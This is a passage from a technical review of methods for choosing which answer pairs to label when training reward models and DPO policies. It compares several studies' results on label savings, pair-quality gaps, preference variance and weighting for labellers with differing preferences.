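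They tested the rule on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless answers, fitting a simple reward model to the output of a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. Across 50 random splits, the reward model predicted held-out labels more accurately when the rule chose its training data than when random selection or any of four other rules did. According to two automated judges, it also picked better answers from sets of eight, but the advantage over D-optimal design was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

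Zhao and Jun's rule is weak when teachers disagree. If teachers split 55 to 45, the fitted gap is 0.2, and finding the majority's choice takes about 20 times as many answers as for a gap of 1. With an even split, more answers never settle the choice, and Zhao and Jun's proofs exclude that case. The rule could therefore waste queries when teachers are divided, just as an entropy rule does. It also isn't designed to measure how much better the winner is.

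### DPO learns more from clear differences

Pairs of answers that are close in quality can be good for training a reward model but bad for DPO. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 language models and compared nine ways of choosing one pair per prompt. A large language model judged the answers. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of pairs, and a separate reward model on the same set. The table shows the change in each score from the starting model, in percentage points.

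| How the pair was chosen | Four benchmarks, after DPO | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always one large and one small model from the same family | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as noise. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was therefore about as good as random selection for the reward model and clearly worse for DPO. Always pairing a large model with a small one was the best choice for DPO but the worst for the reward model, apparently because the pairs lacked variety. Researchers who used only one of these measures could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose.

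The two rules that looked for large quality gaps produced a better model with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. When two answers clearly differ in quality, the judge is less likely to err, and DPO has a bad answer to move away from. Rules that search for the best answer tend to compare two good answers.

Oh and colleagues' selector also selects for large gaps, but it measures them with the model's own implied rewards, among answers from a single model. Melikidze and colleagues predict quality with an ensemble trained on the judge's labels, and their candidates come from models of very different ability, so a large predicted gap is more likely to be real. The advantage of active selection also depends on the training method. Random pairs did much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO, but only when there were many of them.

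Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, apply a similar idea to choosing prompts. They generate five answers per prompt and use an existing reward model to predict the winner of every pair. Preference variance is the average of

(P(A preferred to B) − ½)²

over those pairs. It is close to 0 when the answers are about equally good and reaches 0.25 when every pair has a certain winner. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of the preference variance, so a prompt with almost none can teach the model very little. The bound is loose, since reducing the variance a hundredfold lowers it by a factor of only 4.6, and a large update is not necessarily a useful one.

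In four tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave a higher win rate than training on a random half, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points after correcting for answer length. In another test, training on the top tenth of the UltraFeedback prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. That test didn't include a random tenth, so training on less data may account for some of the difference. Guo and colleagues call the labels human annotations, but a language model produced UltraFeedback's labels. The method also requires a good reward model from the start, and the labels to train that model had to be collected beforehand.

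### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Source of the pairs | Measure of success | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh answers from the model in training | Judge's win rate and benchmarks | Random pairs | No consistent gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed pool | Prediction of human labels | Random pairs | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Zhao and Jun | Fixed pool | Accuracy of the reward model | Random pairs and four other rules | More accurate, sometimes only slightly |
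| Melikidze and colleagues | Answers from 30 models | Benchmarks after DPO | Random pairs | Better results with a sixth of the labels |
| Guo and colleagues | Answers from the starting model | Win rate after DPO | Random half of the prompts | Gain of 0.2 to 3.4 points |
| Asghari and colleagues | Fresh answers from the model in training | Simulated win rate | Training on answers from the original model | Less than a tenth of the labels |

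A fixed pool contains repeats and easy pairs, and skipping them can help a selector a good deal. Fresh answers from one model are more alike, so the selector has less variety to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues used a pool of 30 models, which gave the selector much more variety.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to supply labels in place of a human teacher. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched a conventional one that used 200,000. But the conventional method collected every comparison from the original model before training began, whereas the new one updated the model after each batch, used the stabilising constant and chose pairs on which its estimates of reward were uncertain. The tenfold saving is the combined effect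 of these changes. The forecast that the saving would grow to a thousandfold with a million labels is an extrapolation.

Asghari and colleagues also found that online training without a reward model was not competitive with their method. This may be relevant to Oh and colleagues' result, because online DPO has no separate reward model to generalise from one comparison to many unlabelled answers.

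The strength of the starting model explains less than Oh and colleagues suggest. BAL-PM still saved 31% to 33% of the labels when Melo and colleagues replaced their frozen 7-billion-parameter model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Evidently, some pairs are more useful than others to a reward model even after strong initial training. This is uncertain for policies, because none of the policies in these experiments had more than 9 billion parameters.

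### Selection when people want different things

Each run in Oh and colleagues' experiment took all its labels from a single automated judge. The experiment therefore shows how the two rules perform with one teacher, who may be biased, but does not test selection when human labellers disagree. BAL-PM did learn from human labels, and Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at only 60% to 75%. But BAL-PM treated all the labels as evidence about one common reward, so its success was in predicting the pooled labels.

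The earlier results with real crowds are less encouraging. Zhou and Biyik's active queries did not beat random selection. On PRISM's ratings, Liu, Shi and Sun's selection of prompts alone did not beat it either.

In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (October 2026), Ding, Gao and colleagues simulated people with different preferences, each with a written profile. A 4-billion-parameter model predicted every person's choice between two answers, and the learner could replace 20% of these predictions with the person's true choice. The selector, WAPA, estimates how wrong each prediction is by comparing it with the average prediction of three stronger models. It then gives more weight to people whose preferences are poorly represented in the training data, and to members of a group the developers chose to favour.

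For each person, the data have a quality score U, which is 1 when every label is exactly right. In the main setting, the weight is proportional to (U + 0.5)⁻⁶, so an equal improvement counts about four times as much for a person at 0.6 as for one at 0.9. Without this weighting, a selector that maximises average quality can leave a small group with low scores even when the budget is large enough to raise them.

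The researchers trained policies with DPO on a mixture of true and predicted labels. WAPA's policies predicted people's preferences better than policies trained with random selection or an entropy rule that used the same weights. WAPA's policies closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on predicted labels alone and training on true labels alone. That improvement includes any gain that would have come from choosing 20% of the true labels at random.

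This is good evidence that active selection can work among people with different values when the learner knows who is answering. Each comparison in the training data includes the profile of the person who answered, so two people can give opposite answers without contradicting each other. But the people were simulated, with synthetic preferences, and real annotators may be unwilling or unable to provide the profiles the learner had.

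WAPA can still miss a person whose preferences all the models predict wrongly. Suppose the small model gives answer A a 90% chance, but the person prefers B. If the three stronger models give A an average chance of 30%, the estimated error is 0.57 and the selector is likely to query the person. If they also average 90%, the estimated error is only 0.09, and the person's preference may never enter the data.
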